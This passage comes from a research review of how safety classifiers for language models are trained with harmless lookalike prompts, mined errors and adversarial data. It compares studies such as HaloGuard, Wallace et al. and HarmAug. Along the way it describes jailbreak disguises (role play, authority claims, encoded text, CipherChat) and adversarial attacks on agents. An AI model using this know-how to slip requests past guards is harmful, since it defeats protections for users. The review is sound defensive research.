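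For each harmful subcategory, the constitution lists words that also appear in legitimate requests, along with the legitimate requests most similar to the harmful ones. For arson, the words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the requests include questions about fire-investigation reports and forensic tests. A language model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless mirror in a single step. The mirror keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but has one of nine legitimate purposes, such as history, law, journalism or detection. Both prompts imitate the length and tone of a real prompt, so that unnaturally clean phrasing doesn't reveal the label. If a harmful subcategory has no mirror, the software that assembles the dataset stops with an error.

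The developers also disguise some prompts in the ways attackers do, with role play, claims of authority or encoded text. They apply the same disguises to harmful and harmless prompts so that the classifier doesn't learn to judge prompts by their disguise. When they divide the data into training and test sets, they keep each pair and all its variants and translations in the same set. Otherwise the classifier could do well on a test prompt by recognising its topic from the paired prompt in the training data.

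These mirrors are looser than the edits of Kaushik and his co-authors. The developers see this as an advantage, because a mirror written for a real purpose resembles something a user might send, while a minimal edit can sound artificial. But the prompts in a looser pair also differ more in things other than intent. If the harmless prompts usually sound scholarly, the classifier can learn to treat scholarly prompts as harmless, which attackers could exploit by sounding scholarly. The disguises include educational pretexts, and using them in both harmful and harmless prompts should weaken this shortcut, though the developers don't measure by how much.

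The final dataset contains about 1.26 million prompts. About 35% are harmful, 48% are mirrors (harmless prompts close to a particular harm), and 17% are harmless prompts on general subjects such as programming, cooking or travel. The developers include both kinds of harmless prompt to reduce two kinds of false positive. In a boundary false positive, the classifier flags a legitimate request that is close to a harmful one, such as a question about treating eating disorders. In a baseline false positive, it flags an everyday request that isn't close to any harm, perhaps because of an aggressive tone or unusual formatting. Mirrors address the boundary cases, but training only on mirrors and harmful prompts would give the classifier few examples of ordinary traffic.

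#### The reported scores

The developers measured an average F1 of 90.9 for the smaller guard over seven public tests, with a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a false-negative rate of 9.5%. The best existing guard in their comparison, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard-Qwen, averages 87.0. The larger version of *HaloGuard 1.0* averages 92.0 in some parts of the document and 92.1 in others. Its reported error rates vary more, with a false-positive rate of 3.5% and a false-negative rate of 9.6% in one table, but 4.7% and 7.7% in another. It is therefore unclear whether the extra parameters mainly prevent false alarms or mainly catch more harm.

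The smaller guard's largest leads are on ToxicChat (83.5 against 75.6 for the best competitor) and WildGuardTest (95.9 against 88.9). The developers imitated the style of both datasets' training prompts and took difficult examples from them, so familiarity may explain part of these leads. The guard trails the best competitor on the first version of Aegis, another safety test (86.7 against 91.4), even though the developers also imitated Aegis training data. XSTest would be the obvious test of harmless lookalikes, but the developers trained the guard on XSTest material and don't report a score on it.

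They also report no ablation of the pairs, such as a version trained without mirrors or with the same number of ordinary harmless prompts in their place. They compare their guard only with other companies' guards, so the mirrors may account for only a little of the lead.

#### When only the harmful side has a translation

One failure during development comes closer to a controlled experiment. The developers first translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, and the resulting classifier rated the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. This is an extreme version of the "malware" example, since every training prompt in Chinese script was harmful, so the script alone predicted the label.

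The developers responded by translating both halves of each pair into 46 languages. At first they overcorrected. Harmless translations made up 65.6% of the pool, and the classifier missed more harmful prompts in English. They then capped the number of translations from each subcategory.

The final guards still have trouble outside English, as their error rates by language group show:

| Language group | False positives, 0.8 billion | False negatives, 0.8 billion | False positives, 4 billion | False negatives, 4 billion |
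|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

In the table of results by language, the smaller guard wrongly flags 22.1% of harmless English prompts. It flags harmless Chinese, Japanese and Korean prompts about as often, and those in European languages less often. The developers conclude that it over-flags every non-English language group because they compare these results with its 4.3% false-positive rate on the seven English tests. More worryingly, the guard flags harmless English prompts about five times as often on this data as on those tests. Since it also misses almost no harmful English prompts in this data, it seems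 to be much stricter on it.

The developers call this an internal evaluation, but it is probably PolyGuardPrompts, a public test in 17 languages, because they report identical average F1 scores for both (86.1 and 88.0). If so, the "Indic" row covers only Hindi and the "Southeast Asian" row covers only Thai.

On every test, the guard flags most harmless prompts in the Indic and Southeast Asian languages, even though it trained on mirrors in the same languages. The developers blame thin coverage, noting that harmful prompts make up only 28.7% of the Indic training data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, against 45.4% in English. This can't be the whole explanation, because the share is even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) and for European and Semitic languages (26.7%), where the guard does far better. A shortage of harmful examples would also normally make a classifier flag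 too few prompts. Poor translations or a weaker base model in the Indic and Southeast Asian languages seem at least as likely.

#### The errors that remain

The developers reviewed 1,420 of the guard's errors on English tests against their constitution. They attributed 731 to wrong labels in the tests, counted 648 as real errors and left 41 undecided. They judged that 77% of the prompts the guard had apparently missed were harmless, including "Tell me a joke about men", and that only 3% of its apparent false alarms were harmful. Correcting the labels raises the smaller guard's F1 from 90.9 to 95.3 and lowers its false-negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1%, while its false-positive rate falls only from 4.3% to 3.2%.

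These percentages imply that the sample had about 930 apparent misses and 490 apparent false alarms. Nearly all the apparent false alarms were real errors, and they make up about 70% of the real errors in the sample. On the developers' own reading, false alarms remain the guard's main weakness in English, even though the mirrors are meant to prevent them. The guard might have been much worse without mirrors. The review also can't show which labels are right in any wider sense, because its standard was the constitution that had also produced the training data.

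### Experiments with and without lookalikes

The clearest ablation comes from outside safety. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) at IBM Research trained small language models to decide whether a user's question is ambiguous, so that an assistant can ask for clarification when it needs to. A false alarm here is an unnecessary question to the user. Their hard negatives are questions that look ambiguous but are clear in context, such as "When are the services of this division available?" from a user who has already mentioned working in the Northeast division.

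Many of these examples began as a model's mistakes. He et al. asked the large language model Mistral Large 3 to write ambiguous questions that would fit existing conversations. Human reviewers kept the ambiguous questions as positive examples and used those that turned out to be clear as hard negatives. The final training set has 967 ambiguous questions, 1,800 plainly clear ones and 742 hard negatives.

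A model with 3 billion parameters reached 96.6% accuracy after training on this data, higher than much larger models that were only given instructions. When the researchers left out the hard negatives, accuracy fell sharply on questions that only look ambiguous, as the word-count argument predicts. Without hard negatives, phrases such as "this division" appear mainly in ambiguous questions, so the model isn't trained to check whether the conversation already makes their meaning clear.

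The ablation also removes 21% of the training examples, but losing that many is unlikely to explain a sharp drop on one kind of question. A more serious limitation is that the test contains only 79 hard negatives, which come from the same process as the training ones. The result supports the claim that training on lookalikes fixes errors on similar lookalikes, but it doesn't show how far the benefit extends. The labels for hard negatives are also less certain. Two of the researchers independently labelled 80 test examples and disagreed on four, all of them among the sample's 20 hard negatives.

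#### Pairs of images

In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) tested pairs on image safety, where a small detail such as a gesture or a symbol can change the label. They began with unsafe images and written explanations of what made them unsafe. GPT-4o turned each explanation into an editing instruction, and an image-editing model tried to remove the unsafe detail without changing anything else. They then checked the edits with simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether a flag in the background still looked the same. They didn't use the question of whether the image was safe, because that judgement is difficult for models.

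The process wastes a lot of work. About 72% of the edits failed the automatic check, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest by hand, leaving about 22% of the edits. They ended up with 1,510 pairs.

Eight vision-language models not trained on the task were less accurate on the pairs than on LlavaGuard, the dataset that supplied the unsafe images. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for LLaVA 1.5 to 5 points for GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell from 68.1% to 63.1%. The most common error was to call both images in a pair safe. Current models may do better than these older ones, but the comparison suggests that accuracy on ordinary test images overstates how well a model recognises the details that determine whether an image is safe.

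Helbling and colleagues then trained very simple classifiers on the outputs of existing image encoders, with between 2 and 32 examples per class, and added safe edits of the unsafe images to the training data. Adding these edits raised F1 and the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks unsafe images above safe ones across all thresholds. The better ranking suggests that the edits did more than shift the threshold. The test images were ordinary LlavaGuard images, so the classifiers had not simply learned to recognise traces of editing.

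But the classifiers trained with edited images appear to have had more training images in total, and the study doesn't describe a comparison that added the same number of ordinary images instead. With only two examples per class, almost any relevant image should help. The benefit may also shrink as labelled data grows, as it did with LLM2LLM.

#### Pairs for small judges

The study closest to a safety classifier is by Zangooei and colleagues at Huawei. They trained small judges, models that decide whether an assistant's answer satisfies a criterion. Two of their six criteria concern safety: whether an answer contains criminal content, and whether it contains harmful or offensive content, which they call safety leakage.

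For each labelled answer, one language model writes a new answer to the same question that should get the opposite verdict. A second model compares the two answers in both orders, and the researchers keep the pair only if both comparisons agree with the original label. The judge is then trained both to decide whether a single answer satisfies the criterion and to pick the answer that does from a pair. After training, it evaluates only single answers.

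The researchers offer a mathematical reason why the second task should help with the first. Near its minimum, a loss looks roughly like a parabola, and its curvature measures how quickly the loss rises as a parameter moves away from the best value. Suppose the single-answer loss has curvature a and its minimum at θ₁, while the pair loss has curvature b and its minimum at θ₂. If the two losses have equal weight, training on both leads to

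(a · θ₁ + b · θ₂) / (a + b)

If b is nine times a, the pairs determine 90% of the result, and if b is zero, they have no influence. In a good pair, the answers share their topic and style and differ only on the criterion. The pair loss should therefore be steep for parameters that encode the criterion and flat for those that encode topic and style, so the pairs would improve how the judge applies the criterion without changing how it handles topic and style. This is a conjecture. The researchers support it with the judges' accuracy but did not measure the curvatures.

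The results are in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible verdicts. All the judges are versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model:

| Criterion | Single answers only | With pairs added | Training rows, single answers only | Training rows, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminality | 89.4 | 91.3 | 1,232 | 2,398 |
| Safety leakage | 88.6 | 89.6 | 1,400 | 2,684 |
| Hallucination | 94.9 | 99.6 | 792 | 1,538 |
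| Correctness | 94.5 | 97.7 | 1,156 | 2,134 |
| Tool parameters | 88.8 | 89.9 | 1,392 | 2,612 |
| Sounding like AI | 71.0 | 74.2 | 900 | 1,790 |
| Average | 87.9 | 90.4 | | |

The pairs help on all six criteria, but the gains on the two safety criteria are among the smaller ones. The gain on safety leakage is no larger than the usual variation between repeated runs of the same judge. The gain on criminality is about three times that variation, but the repeated runs all use one trained judge, so they don't show how much retraining it would change the score.

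The best judge also beats Gemini 3.6 Flash, the strongest of three large general-purpose models in the comparison, by an average of 11.8 points. Most of that lead does not depend on pairs, since training on single answers alone gives a lead of 9.3 points. A judge trained only on pairs averages 75.9, only slightly more than the untrained model's 74.5.

Some pairs are also less closely matched than the theory requires. In the researchers' example for safety leakage, a user asks how to pickpocket a stranger. One answer gives brief advice that reads as if it came from a video game, and the other refuses and offers to talk about protecting one's belongings. The answers differ in tone and form as well as safety, so a judge could learn that refusals are acceptable without learning much about which advice is harmful.

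Some of the 3.2-point gain in the correctness result could come from overlap between the training and test data. The researchers split the data by answer rather than by question, so the same question can appear in training with a wrong answer and in the test with a right one. A language model then writes a right answer to pair with the wrong one in training, and that answer may closely resemble the one in the test.

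The amount of training data matters for every row of the table. Adding the pairs nearly doubles the number of training examples, and because every judge makes four passes over its data, it also nearly doubles the amount of training. For criminality, the added examples come from 583 pairs. Zangooei and colleagues didn't train a judge on a similar number of additional ordinary answers, so the 1.9-point gain could come from the pairs, more data, or longer training.

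## The case that ordinary data does as well

Most of the favourable results for training on errors and counterfactual pairs come from comparing a classifier trained with this data to one trained without it, as Zangooei and colleagues did with their judges. Sceptics object that the first classifier also had more data, and more data of any kind usually helps. Three experiments from 2020 and 2021 separated the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount. They mostly support the sceptics, with one important exception, and none of them tested a safety classifier.

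### Splitting the gain in two

Write S(seed) for the score of a classifier trained only on the seed data. Let S(seed + errors) be its score with error-based examples added, and S(seed + ordinary) its score with the same number of ordinary examples added instead. Then

S(seed + errors) − S(seed) = [S(seed + ordinary) − S(seed)] + [S(seed + errors) − S(seed + ordinary)]

Most studies report only the total gain from adding errors to the seed data. That total combines the gain from more data of any kind with the gain from using errors in particular. Suppose a classifier scores 70 on the seed data, 76 with errors added and 75 with ordinary examples added instead. A study that left out the ordinary examples would report a gain of 6 points, although only 1 point came from using errors in particular. If the ordinary examples had raised the score to 78, errors would have done 2 points worse than ordinary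 data, and the study would still have reported a gain of 6.

A developer can compare adding error-based examples to the training data with adding ordinary ones, using either equal numbers or equal spending. Using equal numbers shows whether an error-based example improves the classifier more than an ordinary one does, but a developer deciding which kind to buy needs to compare them at equal spending. If an error-based example costs k times as much as an ordinary one, equal spending means adding k times as many ordinary examples.

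The labelling effort also depends on how the developer finds the errors. To collect 1,000 errors from a classifier that is right 95% of the time, a developer has to label about 20,000 texts. A fair comparison is therefore between training on the errors alone and training on all 20,000 texts, errors included. Training on the errors alone saves some computation but no labelling. This changes when the developer can find errors with almost no labelling, for instance through complaints from users whose harmless requests the system blocked.

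### Edited sentences against fresh ones

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran a comparison of this kind on natural language inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For the premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage", the hypothesis "A man is performing" is an entailment, and changing "performing" to "sleeping" makes it a contradiction.

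Models trained on this task pick up shortcuts, much as safety classifiers do. In SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 premise-hypothesis pairs, words such as "no" and "never" are a strong sign of contradiction. Models that see only the hypothesis can score as much as 35 points above chance on datasets of this type, although the label depends on the premise too. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had asked crowdworkers to make label-flipping edits to SNLI examples partly to weaken such shortcuts, and Huang and colleagues tested what their data was worth as training material. They used three training sets:

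| Training set | Examples | Different words | Different four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed examples from SNLI | 1,700 | 3,500 | 21,500 |
| The same seeds plus edited versions | 8,300 | 4,800 | 42,500 |
| Ordinary SNLI examples | 8,300 | 6,200 | 60,200 |

The ordinary set is a fresh sample from SNLI. It doesn't contain the 1,700 seeds by design, but this should make little difference because the seeds also come from SNLI. Huang and colleagues drew five such samples in case one was unusually good or bad. For each round of training, they fine-tuned RoBERTa (a small language model from 2019) 20 times with varying settings and compared the medians.

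The main test was MNLI, a dataset for the same task. Its premises come from ten sources of text, whereas SNLI's all describe scenes. Adding the edited examples to the seeds raised accuracy, but the ordinary set of the same size did just as well, so the size of the training set is enough to explain the gain.

Huang and colleagues also ran diagnostic tests for particular weaknesses. On most of them, the edited and ordinary sets again gave similar results. The exception was a test that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase doesn't change the correct label, but it can mislead a model that associates negation with contradiction. Models trained with the edited examples did worse on this test than models trained on ordinary examples or on the seeds alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits, which were meant to remove shortcuts, strengthened an association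 already present in the seeds, perhaps because adding a "not" is an easy way to flip a label.

The edits may have had no advantage because an edited example repeats most of its seed. This gives the edited set less variety, with about 30% fewer four-word sequences than the ordinary one. A supporter of counterfactual data could reply that the edited set performed equally well on MNLI despite this, so each new phrase might have taught the model more. But developers pay by the example, and Huang and colleagues assume that a crowdworker needs about as long to edit an example as to write a new one. In that case, the edits offer no obvious value as training data. They cite an experiment on yes-or-no reading questions by Daniel Khashabi and co-authors, who reached a similar result when edits were no cheaper than new questions. Cheaper edits could reverse this conclusion, so it depends on wages and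 software as well as on what models learn.

This evidence is limited because all the edits come from one project's dataset, and the crowdworkers chose for themselves what to change. Huang and colleagues think experts might do better by aiming edits at particular shortcuts, and they still recommend edited examples for testing models. *HaloGuard 1.0*'s mirrors follow a written list of easily confused words and purposes, so they are closer to that kind of targeted data.

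### Paying people to fool a model

Counterfactual edits don't depend on any model's mistakes. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested error mining more directly, comparing errors with ordinary examples in a randomised experiment. Divyansh Kaushik and Zachary Lipton worked on both this experiment and the counterfactual edits.

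Crowdworkers read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answers in the text. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of three groups. One group tried to write questions that a BERT model would answer wrongly, another tried to fool an ELECTRA model, and a control group wrote questions without seeing any model. All three groups worked from the same passages. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and workers in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions. The researchers discarded all of a writer's questions if at least 20% of the checked ones were faulty. The project involved 984 people and cost about $50,000.

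Random assignment matters because people who enjoy tricking a model may also write differently in other ways. Kaushik and colleagues also matched the datasets passage by passage. If k of the five adversarial questions about a passage fooled the model, they put those k questions in one training set. They put k of the five, chosen at random, in a second set, and k ordinary questions about the same passage in a third. For BERT, each set had 11,300 questions.

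They trained several models on these sets, both alone and together with 23,100 existing questions from Natural Questions, an older dataset. Training with the existing questions matches the three-way design, because they serve as seed data. The tests included three adversarial sets from an earlier project, *Beat the AI*, and twelve sets from varied sources, such as biomedical articles, news and school textbooks. Averaging the published exact-match scores, which count an answer only if it matches the reference answer, gives:

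| Training questions | RoBERTa, adversarial tests | RoBERTa, varied tests | BERT, adversarial tests | BERT, varied tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing questions only | 26.7 | 46.6 | 8.9 | 20.2 |
| Plus questions that fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 | 22.7 | 29.3 |
| Plus random questions from people trying to fool BERT | 37.0 | 47.0 | 23.8 | 33.6 |
| Plus ordinary questions | 28.7 | 47.7 | 19.1 | 35.4 |

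Adding ordinary questions raises BERT's average on the varied tests by 15.2 points, while adding the questions that fooled BERT raises it by 9.1. Comparing the fooling questions only with no added data would miss this difference. For RoBERTa, adding the fooling questions lowers the average by 4.4 points compared with adding nothing. The order changes on the adversarial tests, where RoBERTa scores more than 8 points higher with the fooling questions than with the ordinary ones.

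Some of the BERT scores may be wrong. For training on the existing questions plus the adversarial ones, ten of the twelve published scores on the varied tests are identical for BERT and ELECTRA, which suggests a copying error in one of the two. The RoBERTa scores don't have this problem, and neither do the results without the existing questions. In those results, BERT does significantly better with ordinary questions than with adversarial ones on nine of the twelve varied tests. The main exception to the pattern is DROP, a test of numerical reasoning, where adversarial questions often help. DROP's own questions were also collected by having people try to fool a model.

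More surprisingly, the questions that fooled BERT were the least useful adversarial ones. Both models did better on the varied tests when trained on a random selection of the same workers' questions, and about as well or slightly better on the adversarial tests. Supporters of error mining would expect the reverse, since the questions that fooled BERT are the ones with large gradients. Some of those questions may have had wrong reference answers, so that a correct answer from BERT was counted as a mistake. They were also less varied. Each validation set had 1,130 questions, and 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of the fooling ones. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at questions about dates and people, so workers who wanted the bonus learned to avoid them.

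This experiment matched the number of questions but not the cost. The adversarial groups earned bonuses that the control group didn't, so an equal budget would have bought more ordinary questions and probably widened ordinary data's lead on the varied tests.

How strongly the result counts against error mining depends on which tests resemble a classifier's real work. People try to defeat safety classifiers every day but rarely try to make a question-answering system fail, so an 8-point advantage on adversarial tests may be worth more in safety than in question answering. But most traffic comes from ordinary users, and a classifier that handles attackers better and everyone else worse could easily make more errors overall. Attackers also choose their own methods, which may differ from those of paid crowdworkers who spent a few minutes on a passage.

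### What changes after twenty rounds

In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, the workers faced a model that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that error mining needs many rounds to work, with a new model after each one. As the model learns to handle one kind of trick, workers have to find another, and over time the tricks might cover most of what makes the task difficult. They tested this in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*.

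They returned to language inference but reduced it to two labels, entailment or not, and to ten paragraphs from old books, which served as the only premises. With so few premises, they could reach in weeks a density of examples that a full-sized project might need years to collect. Crowdworkers wrote hypotheses in three separate groups:

- With no model, workers wrote ordinary examples.
- With a static model, they tried to fool the same model in all 20 rounds.
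- With a dynamic model, they tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each round on everything the group had written so far.

Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, or 11,000 in total. At least three other workers labelled each hypothesis without seeing the original label, and the researchers discarded those on which the labellers disagreed too much. This left 7,684 examples from the ordinary group, 7,102 from the static group and 6,911 from the dynamic group. The test set contained nearly 1,000 examples that the researchers and other specialists wrote without a model to fool, so its design didn't favour the adversarial groups.

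Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds. Accuracy then leveled off with ordinary data but kept rising with dynamic data. After 20 rounds, the model trained on dynamic data reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model's accuracy was about 79%. Human accuracy was 93.2%. The dynamic data had 10% fewer examples, and the difference in accuracy is statistically significant. Static adversarial data also gave better results than ordinary data by the end, though by a smaller margin.

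The advantage carried over to ALBERT, a model that had not been used to collect the data. It scored 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with static data and 85.8% with dynamic data, so the errors were not just specific to the model the workers had attacked. But the gap between dynamic and ordinary data was only 2.7 points, about half the gap for RoBERTa.

This is the best reply to the sceptics because it meets their standard of comparison and still finds that training on errors works better. It refutes the strong claim that ordinary data always does as well in equal amounts. The more modest claim, that an improvement can't be attributed to the errors without running the comparison, still holds, and Wallace and colleagues' first four rounds illustrate it well.

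The better choice of data also depends on the developer's budget. A dynamic adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because workers took longer to write and check it. For a developer with a small budget, ordinary examples are cheaper and produce a better model. A developer with a large budget reaches a point where more ordinary examples add little, so Wallace and colleagues consider adversarial examples better value in the long run.

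The result also holds only for the ten paragraphs. On MNLI and on HANS, which tests for shortcuts based on word overlap, the models from all three groups did about as well as the initial model, which had seen none of the new data. So the experiment shows that errors can help a model learn a fixed domain more completely, but not that they help it with unfamiliar texts.

The two adversarial experiments may disagree because they used different amounts of data per passage. Kaushik and colleagues' training set for BERT has about three questions per passage, whereas Wallace and colleagues ended up with about 700 hypotheses per paragraph. People writing freely still have plenty of new things to ask after three questions, but by 700 they mostly repeat what others have written. Trying to fool a model that already gets the obvious examples right then leads them to write something new.

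If this explanation is right, a developer should ask how thoroughly ordinary data already covers the classifier's task. Live traffic constantly brings new subjects and phrasings, which resembles the low-density case. A narrow policy with thousands of examples for each rule is closer to the high-density one. *HaloGuard 1.0*'s 1.26 million prompts come to about 430 per subcategory, but that count includes translations and disguised versions, so there are fewer distinct prompts. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that adding 30% more ordinary prompts barely changed a small classifier's accuracy, which suggests that the gains from more safety data can level off too.

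### Variety without looking for errors

In these three experiments, the specially written examples beat ordinary ones only when they were more varied. Huang and colleagues' edited examples were less varied than ordinary ones and had no advantage. Kaushik and colleagues' fooling questions covered a narrower range of question types and did worse on varied tests. Wallace and colleagues' dynamic examples did better, and they were more varied, with about 10% more distinct two-word sequences in sets of equal size. None of the experiments deliberately varied diversity, so they don't show that it caused the differences. But errors may help mainly by making the data more varied, in which case a developer could aim for variety directly.

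*HarmAug*, by Lee and colleagues, expands the training data for a safety classifier without checking which prompts the classifier gets wrong. The team judged the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, an existing safety dataset, too uniform, so they had a language model write 100,000 more, using a few random examples from the dataset as a guide. Other models then wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each prompt, and the teacher model, Llama Guard 3, labelled the results. When the team grouped the training prompts by meaning, the number of clusters rose from 65 to 332 with the new prompts included.

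The student is a DeBERTa model with 435 million parameters. Lee and colleagues also tried a much cruder way to add variety, which swaps, inserts and deletes random words in the existing examples. The AUPR scores, averaged over three training runs, are:

| Test set | Original data | With random word edits | With *HarmAug* prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.787 | 0.839 | 0.879 |
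| ToxicChat | 0.684 | 0.714 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.881 | 0.879 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.827 |
| Average | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.836 |

The new prompts help most on OpenAI's moderation set and ToxicChat and not at all on WildGuardMix's own test portion, as one would expect if they fill gaps in the training data. The student ranks texts considerably better than before, but its classifications at the default threshold improve only slightly, with average F1 rising from 0.727 to 0.736.

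Random word edits produce half of the gain in AUPR without adding any new ideas. If a study of error mining reported a 2-point improvement over the original data, random edits could therefore have produced the same gain. Results also depend on the generator. Lee and colleagues tried six language models, with averages from 0.812 to 0.836. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, produced the most useful prompts, and the worst of the six did slightly worse than random word edits.

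*HarmAug* shows that a developer can substantially improve a safety classifier's performance on unfamiliar tests without mining errors. It can't settle the dispute, though, because Lee and colleagues compare their prompts only with other kinds of augmentation, not with an equal number of additional human-written or naturally occurring prompts or with prompts based on the student's errors. Sceptics criticise other studies for the same gap. Lee and colleagues also found diminishing returns as the number of new prompts grew from 20,000 to 100,000, and suspect that the prompts had become repetitive. This resembles the plateau at which training on errors began to give better results in Wallace and colleagues' experiment.

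Another experiment by Lee and colleagues supports training on errors. Their student classifier and its teacher both failed on CipherChat, an attack that writes harmful requests as character codes, with an AUPR below 0.5. The researchers fine-tuned the student on 25 encoded pairs of requests and answers, mixed with WildGuardMix examples to preserve its earlier training. Its AUPR rose above 0.9 on the attack and stayed above 0.8 on WildGuardMix. They mention no separate encoded pairs for testing, so some of the improvement could be memorisation. Even so, ordinary data contains almost no requests in character codes, and no realistic amount of it would have taught the classifier to read them. When a classifier fails on a whole category of text missing from its training data, a few examples of the failure are likely to help more than a great many ordinary ones.

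More recent projects also design their training data for broad coverage. *BARRED*, a method for training guards on an operator's own policy, starts from a description of the task and a few unlabelled texts. It divides the policy's subject into dimensions and generates examples across them. Broad training carries over to new settings to varying degrees. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports on a guard that checks whether a web agent's actions comply with a policy. After training on four kinds of website, the guard scored about 93% on those four and an average of 90.8% on a fifth kind that it hadn't seen. Error mining could recover little here, because the score fell by only 2 or 3 points.

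*UniGuard* (2026) reports less success with the same benchmark's training data. Adding examples with explicit policies to the training of its 0.6-billion-parameter guard raised the guard's score on the benchmark's test portion from 64.78 to 70.26, but barely improved its results on two other benchmarks. Sceptics say error-based data mostly helps on tests that resemble it, and these results suggest the same can be true of data collected for coverage.

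### The missing test on safety classifiers

The controlled experiments are about five years old and concern language inference and question answering. Their age matters less for small classifiers, because RoBERTa's versions have 125 and 355 million parameters, and Lee and colleagues' student model and Na's 395-million-parameter classifier are roughly that size. Guards with several billion parameters start with much more knowledge and may respond differently to extra data.

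The difference between the tasks probably matters more. An inference model checks a hypothesis against a given premise, whereas a safety classifier applies a policy it has to learn from its training data. People also disagree more about harm than about whether a sentence follows from a paragraph, so apparent errors are less reliable as training examples.

Offensive-language detection is closer to safety classification than question answering is, and Emily Dinan and co-authors compared adversarial with standard data for it in 2019. Kaushik and colleagues report that Dinan's team found people had more trouble fooling models trained on adversarial data over several rounds than models trained on standard data. This agrees with the advantage that adversarial data had on adversarial question-answering tests, but because people were again trying to fool the models, it doesn't show how the models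 would do on ordinary traffic.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared seed data, error-based data and ordinary data on a safety classifier with the amount or the cost held equal. The closest is Yu and colleagues' comparison of rewrites from a tuned and an untuned generator. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), from AWS AI Labs, repeats part of Wallace and colleagues' design. An attacker model uses an archive of attack strategies to write requests meant to make an AI agent break its operator's rules. The developers then train a guard on equal numbers of compliant and violating examples. Training with a fixed archive helps, and updating the archive further reduces the success of attacks in the domains that the guard trained on. This matches the advantage of dynamic over static models. The result supports keeping attacks current, but it does not show whether the same number of ordinary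 requests would have protected the agent equally well.

Such a test would not be expensive for teams that already generate their own data. In 2021, adversarial examples cost twice as much as ordinary ones because of the human labour involved, but language models now write both kinds. In DuoGuard, tuning the generator adds only a third to the generation time. Deng and colleagues discard candidates that the classifier labels correctly. Those that pass the other quality checks would provide, with almost no extra work, a set of ordinary examples for training a second classifier for comparison.

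## The case that error-based data creates new bias

Critics argue that error-based data mostly replaces a classifier's old mistakes with new ones on particular kinds of harmless text, such as posts that mention a minority or requests phrased like an attack. An average score can hide this change, because two classifiers with the same F1 can make quite different mistakes. The evidence comes from hate-speech detection, language inference, chat models and document search. Only hate-speech detection is close to safety classification, but the mechanisms found in the other three could also affect a safety classifier.

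### More false alarms on identity terms

People who insult women or Muslims usually mention them, so identity terms are common in hateful posts. These terms are also common in harmless posts where people describe their own lives or report abuse. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training on counterfactual pairs makes a classifier flag more of these harmless posts.

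The researchers trained classifiers for sexism and for hate speech. The sexism data had 1,244 sexist and 1,610 non-sexist posts, plus 912 non-sexist posts that crowdworkers had made by editing sexist ones. The hate-speech data had about 12,300 posts and 10,900 edited versions, some changed from hateful to non-hateful and others from non-hateful to hateful. Edited posts made up half of the hate-speech training set and a quarter of the sexism training set. They replaced original posts instead of adding to them, so a larger training set can't explain the results.

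The group already knew that pairs help with unfamiliar sources. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021), Sen, Samory and colleagues had found that pairs raise BERT's macro-F1 on such posts from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism and from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech. The 2022 study used two tests that concentrate on identity terms. One consists of tweets that contain them, and the other is HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases that probe 29 specific abilities. For sexism, the researchers used only the HateCheck cases about women. They compared BERT with logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up word weights:

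| Task and test | Classifier | False positives, originals only | False positives, with pairs | False negatives, originals only | False negatives, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | BERT | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, tweets | Logistic regression | 19% | 29% | 71% | 56% |
| Hate speech, tweets | BERT | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, tweets | Logistic regression | 12% | 31% | 93% | 53% |
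| Sexism, HateCheck | BERT | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 32% | 60% | 65% | 32% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | BERT | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 45% | 50% | 47% | 28% |

The false-positive rate rises in seven of the eight rows. Macro-F1 improves in all eight because the classifiers miss far fewer harmful posts, so a developer who looked only at that score would see no problem.

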